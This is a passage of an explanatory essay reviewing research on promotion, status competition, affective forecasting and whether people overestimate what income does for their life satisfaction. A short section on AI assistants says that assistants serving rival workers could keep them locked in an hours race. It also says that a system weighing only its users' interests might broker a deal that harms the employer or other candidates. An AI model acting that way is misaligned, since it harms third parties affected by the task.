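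Anderson and colleagues suspect that people don't get used to respect as they do to money, but nine months is too short to tell. They also cite research in which people who cared most about power and prominence had lower well-being than others. That finding is about wanting status, so having respect may still be good for people.

### Promotion

A promotion usually brings more pay and more work along with the title. *Work progression and job security* (What Works Centre for Wellbeing, 2018) reviewed 17 studies of job security and advancement that followed workers over time. In one, Johnston and Lee (2013) tracked 2,681 employees between 2002 and 2010. Job satisfaction rose by 0.16 standard deviations in the six months after a promotion, then declined, and after two years the gain was no longer statistically significant. Promoted workers also felt more in control of their work and more stressed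 by it, and both changes lasted more than three years. According to the German science news service idw, their overall life satisfaction hardly changed in the long run, while their mental health suffered, with more nervousness and restlessness.

Boyce and Oswald studied more than 1,000 promotions in Britain between 1991 and 2007. A single step, from ordinary employee to supervisor or from supervisor to manager, made no significant difference to mental strain. People who went straight from ordinary employee to manager felt better in the first year, but by the third their strain had worsened compared with that of people who had not been promoted.

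Kosteas found in American data that a promotion raised job satisfaction by about 5%, but the gain faded. Workers who expected a promotion in the next few years were also about 5% more satisfied than those who did not, though some of them may already have had better jobs. Still, if expecting a promotion raises satisfaction about as much as getting one, people may enjoy pursuing a promotion more than its results justify.

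Later studies found that promotion benefits some people more than others. Lup (2018), in *Something to celebrate (or not)*, found that promotion to management increased job satisfaction for men but not for women, and that this difference lasted beyond the year of the promotion. Researchers writing on a London School of Economics blog found a smaller gain for women than for men. The gain remained after they adjusted for the change in income, so the position itself seems to have a benefit beyond the money. But they warned employers not to expect the effect to last more than a year.

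Managers report better lives than other employees, but much of the difference exists before they become managers. In Germany's national household panel, 1,426 people moved into leadership jobs between 2007 and 2017. They were 0.09 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives than other employees before the move, and 0.12 more satisfied after it. Their satisfaction rose slightly over the years around the move, a slightly more positive result than Johnston and Lee's. They did not become happier or less sad, and they were angry more often.

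This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier German finding that people adapt more slowly to status than to income. That finding was about the prestige of occupations, and an accountant promoted to head of the accounts department may still be classed as an accountant.

### The race for rank

The promotion that the worker and her colleague both want is a positional good. The table scores their competition in points of life satisfaction. Getting ahead adds four points, falling behind subtracts four, and working longer hours subtracts three. The table leaves out the extra pay to keep the sums simple. Each cell gives the worker's result first and her colleague's second.

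| | Colleague keeps normal hours | Colleague works longer |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker keeps normal hours** | 0, 0 | −4, +1 |
| **Worker works longer** | +1, −4 | −3, −3 |

Two people with equal status might both work longer to get ahead of each other. Their extra hours cancel out, so their status stays equal, but they work a combined 14 more hours a week.

If a psychologist showed them the table, they would learn nothing and keep working late. Now suppose they have overrated the promotion, and getting ahead or falling behind changes life satisfaction by only two points. If only the worker finds this out, she can go home on time and lose two points instead of three. If both find out, both go home and lose nothing. Information can therefore help people who overestimate the prize, even if only one of them has it, but it can't help people competing for a prize they have judged correctly.

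Those people need an agreement. If both promise to keep normal hours, each is three points better off than in the race. Each could still gain a point by secretly breaking the promise, so someone has to be able to check their hours. A penalty of slightly more than one point for working longer would make normal hours the better choice for both, so neither would incur it.

The agreement also has to include everyone who is competing. If a third colleague doesn't join and works late, she gets ahead of them both. This is one reason to limit hours for a whole workplace or country. Such a limit has drawbacks that the table leaves out, because the extra hours may produce something that customers or patients need, and an employer may learn from the contest who would do the job best.

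### An assistant for one worker or for both

An AI assistant that cares only about the worker's life satisfaction should tell her to stay late, because she would lose another point if she went home while her colleague stayed. Her colleague's assistant would give him the same advice, so the two assistants would keep the workers competing by each serving its own user faithfully.

Assistants could even start a contest. Suppose again that the promotion is worth only two points either way. If the hours needed to compete leave a worker three points worse off, neither will compete. If assistants take over enough of the work to halve that loss to 1.5 points, each worker gains by competing whatever the other does, and both end up 1.5 points worse off than before the assistants arrived.

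An assistant that serves both workers should suggest that they agree to stop, because together they lose six points if both work longer and nothing if neither does. Advising each of them separately to go home would not be enough, since either would do better to ignore the advice. The assistant would have to help them make a promise that each could check the other was keeping. The worker's own assistant could propose the same deal if her colleague or his assistant had some way to accept it. In either case, a system that considered only its users' interests might arrange a deal that harms the employer or the other candidates.

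### How much is error and how much is competition?

The main argument that people pursue income rank too much is about competition. If income rank is what matters, as Boyce and colleagues concluded, one person can rise only when someone else falls, so a group can waste a great deal of effort competing for rank even if no one in it holds a false belief.

But Boyce and colleagues' figures also limit how much effort getting ahead is worth. Even in a group of two, where one person is at the bottom and the other at the top, moving from level to ahead covers only half the range. That would add about three points of life satisfaction if we compare different people, and 0.6 if we compare people with themselves. These figures are only a rough guide, because the study looked at regions and age groups rather than pairs of colleagues. Still, if 0.6 is closer to the truth, someone who gives up free time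 worth three points to get ahead has either overestimated how much rank will improve her life satisfaction or wants it for another reason.

Error is a more plausible explanation in the case of promotion. After a promotion, the average worker is more satisfied with the job for a year or two and more stressed for longer than that, with little lasting change in life satisfaction. People who take the job expecting to be much more satisfied with their lives are probably wrong, though those who take it for the pay or for more control over their work may get what they wanted.

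There is less reason to think that people pursue respect too much. Respect seems to help them, and much of the benefit comes from feeling accepted, which isn't scarce. There is also little basis for saying that people misjudge respect, since Anderson and colleagues knew of no research on how people expect it to affect their well-being. Researchers can't call any pursuit of status a mistake without knowing what people expected from it, and they have asked about only a few kinds of status, such as academic tenure.

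## Do people overestimate what money and status will do for them?

A worker who accepts longer hours for a better life is relying on an affective forecast, a prediction of her own future feelings. Psychologists have compared many such forecasts with what people later felt, and they usually find that people overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them. They call this the impact bias. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) point out that someone who overestimates the pleasure of a new car might have done better to spend the money on something else. The bias arises partly because people imagining an event forget what else will be on their minds. Football fans imagining a win, for example, don't think about their deadlines at work.

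### Sunshine and life satisfaction

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) studied a closely related error, the focusing illusion. They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life, from −5 to +5. Others guessed how a student who shared their values and interests, at another of the four universities, would answer. Californians and Midwesterners were about equally satisfied, differing by only 0.01 points after adjustment for the students' backgrounds. Yet both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied, the Midwesterners by 0.57 points and the Californians by 0.64.

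The students were right that Californians were more satisfied with their winters than Midwesterners were, by about four points. Their mistake was to think that winters would matter much when someone rates their whole life. People comparing the two regions notice the climate because it is the most obvious difference, but people living in either one mostly think about other things. Students rated climate as more important to the well-being of someone in the other region than to that of someone in their own. When Schkade and Kahneman adjusted for how satisfied people expected the other student to be with the winter, California's imagined advantage disappeared.

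Knowing someone in a situation seems to help people judge what it is like. The same paper reports a survey of 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known a paraplegic person expected bad moods to outnumber good ones, by 43% to 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative expected good moods to outnumber bad ones, by 53% to 20%.

Schkade and Kahneman warned that "nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think," but added in a footnote that this exaggeration is less severe for things that really are important. Their students rated money as one of the most important influences on satisfaction with life, and climate as a lesser one. People could therefore greatly overestimate the effect of climate and still be nearly right about income.

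### Time in a bad mood

Kahneman and colleagues (2006) tested beliefs about income. They asked employed women in Texas what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood. The women also guessed the percentage for people in various circumstances.

| Groups compared | Time in a bad mood, reported | Time in a bad mood, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under $20,000 / over $100,000 | 32% / 20% | 58% / 26% |
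| No health insurance / excellent benefits | 27% / 22% | 50% / 19% |
| Close supervision at work / little supervision | 37% / 19% | 64% / 22% |
| Women over 40, alone / married | 21% / 23% | 41% / 28% |

The women predicted a gap of 32 percentage points in bad moods between the two income groups, but the reported gap was 12. They overestimated bad moods much more for the lower-income group (by 26 points) than for the higher-income group (by six).

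They also exaggerated the effects of the other circumstances, and overestimated the effect of health insurance much more than that of income. Supervision seems to matter more than income. Closely supervised women spent a larger share of their working time in a bad mood than women with little supervision, by 17 percentage points. A worker who takes a better-paid job under a more intrusive boss may therefore be worse off, although women in low spirits may also notice their supervisors more.

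The samples were small. The reported figures for income come from 64 women with incomes below $20,000 and 59 with incomes above $100,000, and each prediction is the average of 83 guesses. If the time women spend in a bad mood has a standard deviation of about 25 points, the true gap between the two income groups could plausibly be from 3 to 21 points, but even 21 is well short of the 32 the women predicted.

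Kahneman and colleagues explain the exaggeration partly by attention. Someone who has just won a lottery thinks about it many times a day, but after a while she goes back to enjoying or disliking ordinary things such as breakfast and television. People imagining her life think about the win and overlook those ordinary things.

Their other explanation is about time use. People who imagine being richer tend to picture leisure, such as golf or a large television. But American data from 2004 show that women with family incomes above $100,000 spent 27% of their waking time working and commuting, while women with family incomes below $20,000 spent 19%. The richer women spent 20% on passive leisure such as watching television, compared with 34% for the poorer women. In a separate survey, women in Columbus, Ohio, rated their happiness during each kind of activity from 0 to 6. Passive leisure scored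 4.21, and work and commuting scored 3.94, the lowest of all.

Weighting each activity's happiness rating by its share of the day gives an average of 4.14 for the poorer women and 4.13 for the richer ones, and the same calculation for stress gives 1.58 and 1.63. This assumes that an hour of work feels the same on either income, which may be false because well-paid jobs can be more interesting. Still, it suggests that the richer women were not spending their days in more enjoyable ways. Similarly, the worker with the job offer would get a raise but spend seven more hours a week on the activity that people enjoyed least.

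### Fear of having less

The women in Texas were guessing about other people, and only at the two ends of the income scale. *From wealth to well-being?* (Aknin, Norton and Dunn, 2009) covered ten incomes, from $5,000 to $1 million. In the first survey, 429 Americans rated their own lives from 0 to 10 and predicted the rating of someone at each income. In the second, 315 Americans also predicted how they would rate their own lives at each income, on a scale of 0 to 100.

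The predictions were fairly accurate at $90,000 and above. At $55,000 and below they were far too low, and people were nearly as pessimistic about themselves as about others. People were also right that the difference between $90,000 and $125,000 is small, but they expected the difference between $25,000 and $35,000 to be much larger than it was. Aknin and colleagues conclude that people may work hard out of fear of having less, rather than to have more. Someone with this fear might refuse a $10,000 pay cut in exchange for a day off each week, even if the day off would do her more good than the money.

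If fear of loss is the cause, people with more to lose should perceive a stronger link between income and happiness. The evidence for this is weak. Richer respondents did not perceive a stronger link in the first survey. In the second they perceived a slightly stronger one, but the result just missed statistical significance.

The low-income respondents may not have been typical, since students and retired people can have small incomes and comfortable lives. Aknin and colleagues reply that the average age in the lowest income groups was in the mid-thirties, and that ages varied about as much as in the other groups. But the second survey had only 22 people with incomes below $15,000.

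A more serious problem with treating the gloomy predictions as mistakes is that people may be predicting how it would feel to lose income. A woman on $90,000 who imagines living on $25,000 probably pictures a mortgage she can no longer pay. The researchers compared such predictions with the ratings of people who live on $25,000 now, many of whom may never have had a mortgage like hers. Losing most of her income could be as bad as she fears, at least for a time. Aknin and colleagues accept that people often spend in line with their income and that a loss can therefore do real harm. Their surveys show that people misjudge the lives of those who earn less, but are weaker evidence that people misjudge how a loss would affect them.

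The surveys also suggest that people above the median income should predict the effect of a raise almost correctly. Yet Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião's respondents, who earned about $60,000 on average, expected several times too much from an extra 20%. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. People asked about a 20% raise think about the change, while people asked to rate life at a series of incomes think about living on each one.

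Cone and Gilovich, in *Understanding money's limits* (2010), argue that people form such judgments in response to how the question is asked, so some questions may bring out accurate intuitions about money that others miss. In their first study, people ranked a set of known relationships by strength instead of estimating the effect of income alone. A person could know that her health affects her happiness more than her salary does and still greatly overestimate the salary's effect when asked only about that. Knowing the right order might be enough if she were choosing between a raise and her health.

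### Winning and losing tenure

The best-known forecasts about status concern tenure, a permanent university post. For *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues wrote to 97 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin who had not yet come up for tenure, and 33 predicted how happy they would be if they got it and if they didn't. The psychologists compared these forecasts with the happiness of 67 people who had already had their decision, 47 of whom had received tenure. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

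| | Got tenure: forecast | Got tenure: reported | Missed tenure: forecast | Missed tenure: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Next five years | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. The reported difference was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Their forecasts for the second five years were accurate. They knew they would get used to the result but expected it to take longer than it did, a mild case of adaptation neglect.

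Only seven people had missed tenure within the previous five years, so the real difference between success and failure could be as large as about two points. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the people who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who failed may have been people who minded it less. Tenure brings security as well as prestige, so the forecasts weren't only about status.

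The assistant professors underestimated their happiness after failing by 1.3 points, about twice as much as they overestimated it after succeeding (0.7 points). When Gilbert and colleagues combined this study with two others, on romance and on an election, they also found a substantial bias for bad outcomes and one close to zero for good outcomes.

People may fail to foresee how well they will console themselves after a disappointment. A month after the 1994 election for governor of Texas, supporters of the losing candidate had a higher opinion of the winner than before the vote, although he had not yet taken office. They had not expected their opinion to improve. If people adjust in the same way after losing a promotion, the fear of missing out may keep more of them at work than the hope of success does.

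### Forecasts over five years

The studies of income and tenure compared one group's forecasts with another group's lives. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* (Bertoni and Corazzini, 2018) instead used the German household panel to compare people's forecasts with their own answers five years later. From 1991 to 2004, participants in the panel reported how satisfied they were with their life and how satisfied they thought they would be in five years.

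They also describe earlier work on the panel by the economist Hannes Schwandt, who found that people make different mistakes at different ages. Young adults expect their lives to get better and are disappointed, while old people expect a decline that doesn't happen.

Neither question in the panel mentions money or any particular event, so the errors don't depend on a researcher drawing attention to one thing. But the answers also don't show what people expected to make them happier. A 25-year-old who expects to be happier at 30 may be thinking of a salary, a marriage or nothing in particular. Schwandt's finding fits the idea that young people expect too much from their careers, but other explanations fit just as well.

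Bertoni and Corazzini add that disappointment may do harm. People whose satisfaction had fallen short of their forecast reported lower satisfaction the following year, while those who had done better than they expected saw no gain. If this also applies to pay, a worker who expects 6.8 points from a raise but gets one point could end up less satisfied than a colleague who expected one point and got it. Bertoni and Corazzini do not claim to have shown cause and effect, because a lasting misfortune could both make satisfaction fall short of the forecast and lower it the next year.

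### Did people misunderstand the question?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual method exaggerates the impact bias. In this method, psychologists ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, they ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about the event.

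Researchers had some students imagine that their candidate had won a presidential election and answer the question "In general, how happy will you feel?" Three-quarters said afterwards that they had taken it to mean how happy they would feel when the result came to mind. In another study, supporters of John McCain predicted before the 2008 election that they would be very unhappy if Barack Obama won. A few days after his victory, those who rated their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted, while those who rated their feelings about the result were as unhappy as they had predicted.

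A study of exam grades shows how much the wording of a question can matter. On a scale from 1 to 9, students predicted an average happiness of 4.4 in the week after a disappointing grade, and those who got one reported 6.4. Other students first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. These students predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0, so making the question clearer removed about two-thirds of the error.

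Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies. People overestimated their reactions by 0.8 standard deviations when researchers waited a while before asking about feelings in general. For the other combinations of question and timing, the average error was between −0.01 and 0.37 standard deviations.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis had left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified others and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. By their calculation, people overestimated their feelings by roughly 0.35 to 0.5 standard deviations even when researchers asked about the event itself.

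Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, defended their coding and reported a new experiment. People who had read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article, and their average prediction was 4.9 out of 9. Readers who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.3, which was not significantly lower, while those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9. People had predicted their first reaction quite well, but it faded very quickly.

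Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood. That is the error that matters for the worker with the job offer, because most of the time she won't be thinking about her salary. The two sides disagree about how large the error is, and the exam study suggests that unclear questions have made it look larger than it is. If a value learner asked her how happy a raise would make her "in general", she might predict how she will feel on payday.

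This criticism applies less to the study of women in Texas. The women estimated what percentage of the time people spend in a bad mood, and few would take that to mean how people feel when they think about their income. The criticism applies more to Aknin and colleagues' surveys, because someone asked to rate life on $25,000 may partly be rating the income itself.

People can mispredict their feelings even when the question is clear. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, had 295 people predict how they would feel about an event already in their diary, such as a grandson's birthday or dinner at a mother-in-law's house. The researchers phoned each person within eight hours of the event to ask how they felt about it. On a scale from 1 to 10, people had predicted 7.0 on average and reported 7.5. They were too pessimistic about pleasant events and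 more so about unpleasant ones. These were mostly small, familiar occasions, so the result may not apply to a new job. But it doesn't support the idea that people generally expect too much from good things.

### How much of the illusion survives?

Kahneman and colleagues called the belief that a high income goes with a good mood "mostly illusory", because richer people were "barely happier than others in moment-to-moment experience". Their evidence included a correlation of 0.06 between income and happiness among 745 women in Columbus, and one of 0.01 between personal income and happiness among 374 workers who rated their feelings about every 25 minutes through a working day. The workers with higher family incomes were angrier and more tense, though also more excited.

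A sample of 745 is too small to distinguish a weak relationship from none. The margin of error around 0.06 runs from about −0.01 to 0.13, which includes the correlation of 0.09 in Killingsworth's much larger smartphone sample. The later data are consistent with the 2006 figure in finding a weak relationship, but they also establish that the relationship is real. People who think the rich are in a better mood are right, so "mostly illusory" was too strong.

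The finding that people exaggerate the relationship does not depend on that correlation. The women in Texas predicted a gap in bad moods about 2.6 times as large as the reported one. Even if the true gap was at the top of its plausible range, they overestimated it by about half.

In the two American studies of income, people judged the lives of high earners fairly well but thought that low earners were much more miserable than they were. The assistant professors also overrated success, but they were more wrong about failure. A worker with the same fears may accept the longer week because she thinks that life on less money, or without the promotion, would be worse than it is, even if she doesn't expect the longer week to make her very happy. This evidence gives less support to the popular idea that people chase wealth because they imagine that the rich are blissfully happy.

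## What do people choose after seeing the evidence on income and satisfaction?

People could be wrong about what money will do for them without the mistake changing their choices. The studies of forecasts can't rule this out, because they compared predictions with feelings and did not observe decisions. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião ran an experiment to test whether beliefs about money affect choices. They showed a randomly chosen half of their respondents evidence that a raise adds little to life satisfaction, then asked everyone to choose between more money and other things, such as sleep. If people accept longer hours because they overrate the money, those who saw the evidence should be less willing to accept them.

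The economists recruited 3,002 US residents in April 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. After excluding people who failed a check for AI-written answers and people with the most extreme beliefs about what a raise does for the average person, they had 2,775 respondents. These respondents were younger, better educated and more left-wing than Americans in general. They also spend free time earning small sums online, so extra income may matter more to them than to most people.

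### Better than getting married

Most people have never put a number on their satisfaction with life, so the survey gave respondents a feel for the scale. It asked them to rate their own lives from 0 to 100, then listed how much researchers had found other events change life satisfaction. Life satisfaction falls by 7.9 points in the year after a spouse's death and by 5.2 after the loss of a job. It rises by 4.6 points after a wedding and by 3.1 during four weeks off Facebook. Respondents then estimated how much an unexpected 20% raise would change their own satisfaction over the next 12 months. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião call this change the marginal satisfaction from income.

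On average, respondents expected to gain 6.8 points from a raise, more than the 4.6 points they had just read that marriage adds. They predicted a smaller gain of 5.2 points for an average person on $50,000 a year, which is still about five times the benchmark of one point. Only 6% of respondents thought the average person would gain one point or less.

The list of examples may have raised these answers. All four effects were larger than three points, and respondents with no idea how much a raise matters might have picked numbers close to those they had just seen. The wording may also explain part of the gap between the two predictions. The survey described the average person as already satisfied at 75 out of 100, while respondents rated their own lives at 62 on average, so they may have thought they had more room to improve than the average person did.

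The people chosen to see the evidence then went through three screens. The first reported that, in a large American survey from 2018, a 20% higher income was associated with about one more point of life satisfaction. The second cited the Swedish lottery study as evidence that the money itself causes a gain of about that size. The third gave possible reasons why the effect is so small: people get used to having more and start to want more, and their satisfaction may depend more on health, relationships and stress at work. Half of this group spent about four minutes or longer on the screens.

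Everyone who saw the evidence received the same benchmark, whatever they earned. That is reasonable if, as Killingsworth found, happiness rises with log income. The link between income and satisfaction among the respondents was also broadly consistent with the benchmark.

Everyone then estimated the effect of a raise again. Those who had seen the evidence expected a raise to add 4.2 points to their own satisfaction, compared with 6.9 in the control group, which had not seen it. For the average person, they expected 2.5 points, compared with 5.8 in the control group. They corrected most of their overestimate for other people, but a little under half of their overestimate for themselves.

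### How a raise can teach the wrong lesson

It may seem odd that people who have lived through raises and pay cuts don't know what money does for them. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião suggest that the reason is adaptation neglect, which means failing to allow for the way a gain fades when predicting how one will feel. Their model of it begins with an equation for life satisfaction, which in simplified form is:

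satisfaction = (1 + θ) × β × income − θ × β × usual income + everything else

Here β is the lasting effect of a raise on satisfaction, and θ is the extra effect at first. "Usual income" is the income a person is used to, and it gradually catches up with what she earns. Suppose she gets a 20% raise, and for a raise of that size β is 1 point and θ is 2. In the first year her usual income hasn't moved, so her satisfaction rises by 3 points. If her usual income then closes half of the remaining gap each year, the gain shrinks to 2 points in the second year and 1.5 in the third, and eventually settles at 1.

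The person in the model learns by comparing changes. She remembers that the year of her raise was three points better than the year before, and she sees the same thing happen to her friends. The later decline is harder to notice, because other things also happen in those years, such as an illness or a new baby. She concludes that a raise is worth three points for good. She also had some belief about money before any of this, and her final belief is a weighted average of that starting belief and her experience. If w is the weight on the starting belief, the average error across people is:

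average error = w × (starting belief − β) + (1 − w) × θ × β

The first term is the error people started with, and the second comes from neglecting adaptation. If they started with the right belief, the first term is zero, and experience makes their predictions worse because each raise seems to confirm that the gain is three points. The model also implies that people make larger errors about themselves than about others, because a person learns more about herself than about anyone else from her own raises.

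### Is adaptation neglect enough?

The survey's figures allow a check on this explanation. Respondents' average error about themselves was 5.8 points, the difference between 6.8 and 1. If people started with the right belief, as the economists assume when they derive their predictions, and β is 1, the formula becomes 5.8 = (1 − w) × θ. Since w can't be negative, θ must be at least 5.8, and a 20% raise must add at least 6.8 points in its first year. If people put a quarter of the weight on their starting belief, the first-year effect has to be 8.7 points, more than people lose in the year after a spouse dies.

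The German panel does not support an effect that large. Di Tella and colleagues estimated that 65% of the first-year effect of income had gone after four years. If the remaining 35% is worth one point, the first-year effect is about 2.9 points and θ is 1.9, so neglecting adaptation could account for at most 1.9 of the 5.8 points, or about a third. The comparison between income and occupational prestige suggested that a little under a fifth of the effect lasts, but that figure is less reliable because the effect of prestige seems to have grown over the same years. Even if only a fifth lasted, the first-year effect would be only five points.

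The lasting effect in Germany was too small to distinguish from zero, so the share that fades could be well above 65%. A stronger objection is that the first-year effect is too small. By the German estimates, a 20% rise in household income adds about 0.4 points out of 100 in the first year, and the model requires at least 16 times as much. Errors in reported income make such estimates too low, but probably by much less than a factor of 16.

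Something else must have raised people's expectations. They may have started out expecting too much, which the economists' formula allows for. If experience alone would lead them to expect 2.9 points but they expect 6.8, their starting belief must have been higher than 6.8. If experience and the starting belief had equal weight, that belief would have been 10.7. Experience would then be partly correcting people's expectations rather than misleading them.

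Memory could also be responsible. Someone who recalls the week her bonus arrived, or the holiday she spent it on, may remember a much larger gain in satisfaction than her average for that year. Asking only about a raise can also produce the focusing illusion. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because under each of them people would expect too much and lower their estimates after seeing the evidence.

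The survey question is also badly suited to detecting adaptation neglect. It asked about the next 12 months, but the one-point benchmark is a long-run effect, because the lottery winners answered years after their draw. If the right answer for the first year is 2.9 points, the average error is 3.9 points instead of 5.8. Someone who neglected adaptation completely could still get the first year right. To detect the neglect, researchers would have to ask how much the raise will affect satisfaction several years later.

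*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) compared the five-year forecasts of life satisfaction that people in the German panel made soon after a major event with their later satisfaction. Widowed people underestimated their later satisfaction by 0.63 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Those who had become unemployed or disabled were also too pessimistic, and newlyweds were too optimistic.

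The errors were about as large among people who stayed widowed or disabled, so unexpected remarriage or recovery doesn't explain them. Some of the newly bereaved may have felt uncomfortable telling an interviewer that they expected to feel better, but the errors are still fairly good evidence that people neglect adaptation. Odermatt and Stutzer did not study changes in income. However, a summary of their work on idw says that people adapt easily to material goods, which suggests that people also adapt to having more money and could fail to anticipate this.

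### What people chose

After giving their second estimates, respondents compared the job offers with normal and longer hours. They also compared two similar pairs, in which the better-paid job meant a longer commute or less sleep. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues had posed a similar choice between sleep and income in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* For each pair, respondents said which job they would choose and which they thought would be more satisfying, on a scale from 1 to 4 where higher numbers favoured the better-paid job.

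The economists also studied decisions that people were really facing. Before anyone saw the evidence, an AI interviewer asked each respondent about such a decision and summarised it as a choice between two options. One person was choosing between a career in law and one in the circus. Another was thinking of delaying cancer treatment to avoid losing income, and a third was weighing a second child against her earnings. More often, people were considering a better-paid job or extra work that would leave less time for family or rest.

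A language model then identified which option would bring in more money. The economists dropped decisions where this was unclear or where the respondent thought the interviewer's summary was inaccurate, which left 1,711.

The table gives the average answers, first for the control group and then for the people who saw the evidence. An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the evidence had no effect.

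| Trade-off | Which would you choose? | Which would be more satisfying? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more pay, 20% longer hours | 2.45 / 2.36* | 2.36 / 2.27* |
| 20% more pay, 80% longer commute | 1.92 / 1.85 | 1.88 / 1.81 |
| 30% more pay, six hours' sleep instead of eight | 2.81 / 2.75 | 2.65 / 2.61 |
| Average of the three job choices | 2.39 / 2.32* | 2.30 / 2.23* |
| The respondent's own decision | 2.47 / 2.41 | 2.31 / 2.21* |

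The better-paid option became less appealing in every row. For people's own decisions, the shift in what they would choose was about as large as for the job offers, but it could easily be due to chance. The results for these decisions also depended more on how the economists sorted the cases, such as whether they left out ambiguous ones.

All of these shifts are small. The average of the three job choices would fall by as much if one person in 13 moved down a single step in each scenario and nobody else changed their answers. A step can be as small as going from "definitely" to "possibly" choosing the same job. Popular accounts can easily make the shifts seem larger. Hidden Brain's newsletter item *How money influences our life choices* reported that people became less likely to choose the better-paid job, but not how much less likely.

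### If the whole error disappeared

The evidence removed only part of the error, so a complete correction might change choices more. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião estimated that each one-point fall in what people expected from a raise lowered the average job choice by 0.028. They did not extend this estimate to the whole error of 5.8 points, but multiplying the two gives a fall of about 0.16, from 2.39 to 2.23. Given the margin of error around 0.028, the fall could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.28. If the first-year effect is the right benchmark, the whole error is only 3.9 points and the fall is about 0.11.

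This rough extrapolation suggests that people's willingness to give up time for money mostly does not depend on overestimating how much the money will raise their satisfaction. Many workers who expect the raise to add 6.8 points would choose the longer week even if they expected it to add only one point, whether to pay the rent or out of habit.

The extrapolation assumes that every point of error matters equally, which the experiment can't confirm. It lowered the average expectation only to about four points, and people might react more strongly once they believed the gain was close to nothing. But differences within the control group suggest an effect of similar size. Respondents who had expected ten points more from a raise than others did were only about 0.27 steps more willing to work the longer hours.

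The answers about satisfaction are harder to explain. A worker may choose the better-paid job for her children's sake, but that is no reason to think it will make her more satisfied. Those who saw the evidence had just lowered their estimate of what a 20% raise would add by 2.7 points. Anyone who had thought the two jobs about equally satisfying should then have expected more satisfaction from the one with shorter hours, yet the average answer for the job with longer hours fell by only 0.09.

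For a 2.7-point change to matter so little, people would have to differ enormously in how much better or worse they thought the longer week would be. The standard deviation of their estimates would have to be about 30 points, while that of life satisfaction itself was only about 24 points among these respondents. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, it would have to be about 17 points, more than three times the effect of losing a job. Careless answers could partly explain why the change mattered so little, but it seems more likely that people comparing two jobs form a general impression of each and make little use of the number they gave a few minutes earlier. If so, a value learner that took the stated 6.8 points as the reason for people's choices, and corrected for the error in it, would correct too much.

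### How much did people really change their minds?

The estimate of 0.028 is the change in choices divided by the change in beliefs, so an error in either would distort it. People who had just read a summary of the science may have lowered their estimates because that seemed to be the expected answer. If only half of the reported change in belief was sincere, each point of real change had twice the estimated effect, and removing the whole error would lower the average job choice by about 0.32. But people may also have adjusted their job choices to fit what the researchers seemed to want, in which case the true effect is smaller than the one in the table.

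The evidence may also have affected choices without changing what people think of money. The third screen mentioned health, relationships and stress, which could have made free time seem more valuable. Adrjan, Balgova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Job Ads as Signals* that people take higher pay as a sign of a more stressful job, so some respondents may have turned down higher pay to avoid stress that the offer never mentioned. Both groups saw the same kinds of offer, so this alone would not create a difference between them, but it could if one group had just read about stress at work.

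A follow-up survey about a month later gives some idea of how sincere the change was, because any wish to give the expected answer had probably weakened by then. About 79% of respondents took part. Those who had seen the evidence expected a 20% raise to add 5.4 points to their own satisfaction, compared with 6.4 in the control group. This one-point difference is a little over a third of the earlier one. Some people had therefore changed their minds, while others had forgotten the evidence or never really believed it.

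People's beliefs about money also seem less settled than they think. In the control group, 70% said they were very or extremely confident in the figure they gave for themselves. Yet the group's figures from a month apart had a correlation of only 0.46.

The follow-up can't show whether the effect on choices lasted. Fewer people answered, and the difference in beliefs was smaller, so the estimates were about three times less precise for the job offers and even less precise for real decisions. By then 72% of respondents had made the decision they had discussed with the AI interviewer, and about a quarter of those had gone against their earlier preference. The estimated effect of beliefs on real decisions was slightly in the wrong direction, but the margin of error was about ten times as large as the estimate.

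Macedo Rubiao and Perez-Truglia (2026) also planned to test whether people who saw the evidence did less paid work. In the public registration of the experiment, *The Perceived Effect of Income on Happiness*, they listed the number of surveys that respondents would complete over the following 30 days. They left this measure out of their main analysis because respondents were badly wrong about how many surveys they had completed, so the experiment offers no reliable evidence that anyone worked less.

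Information about peers' incomes does seem to change how much people work. *Keeping up with the Jansens* (Gorodnichenko, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that changed what people in Dutch households believed about their peers' incomes. Those who came to think they ranked lower were more likely to be employed later, and those who came to think they ranked higher became substantially happier. The two experiments took place in different countries and measured different things, so they can be compared only loosely. But they suggest that telling a worker what her colleagues earn could lengthen her hours more than showing her evidence about life satisfaction would shorten them.

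## Do people go on earning after money has stopped serving them?

The worker who still takes overtime after paying off her debt may have stopped asking what the money is for. This could be one reason why people who learned that a raise adds little to life satisfaction mostly still chose the better-paid job. To test whether people forget why they are earning, psychologists have designed tasks in which extra earnings are useless.

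### Working for points

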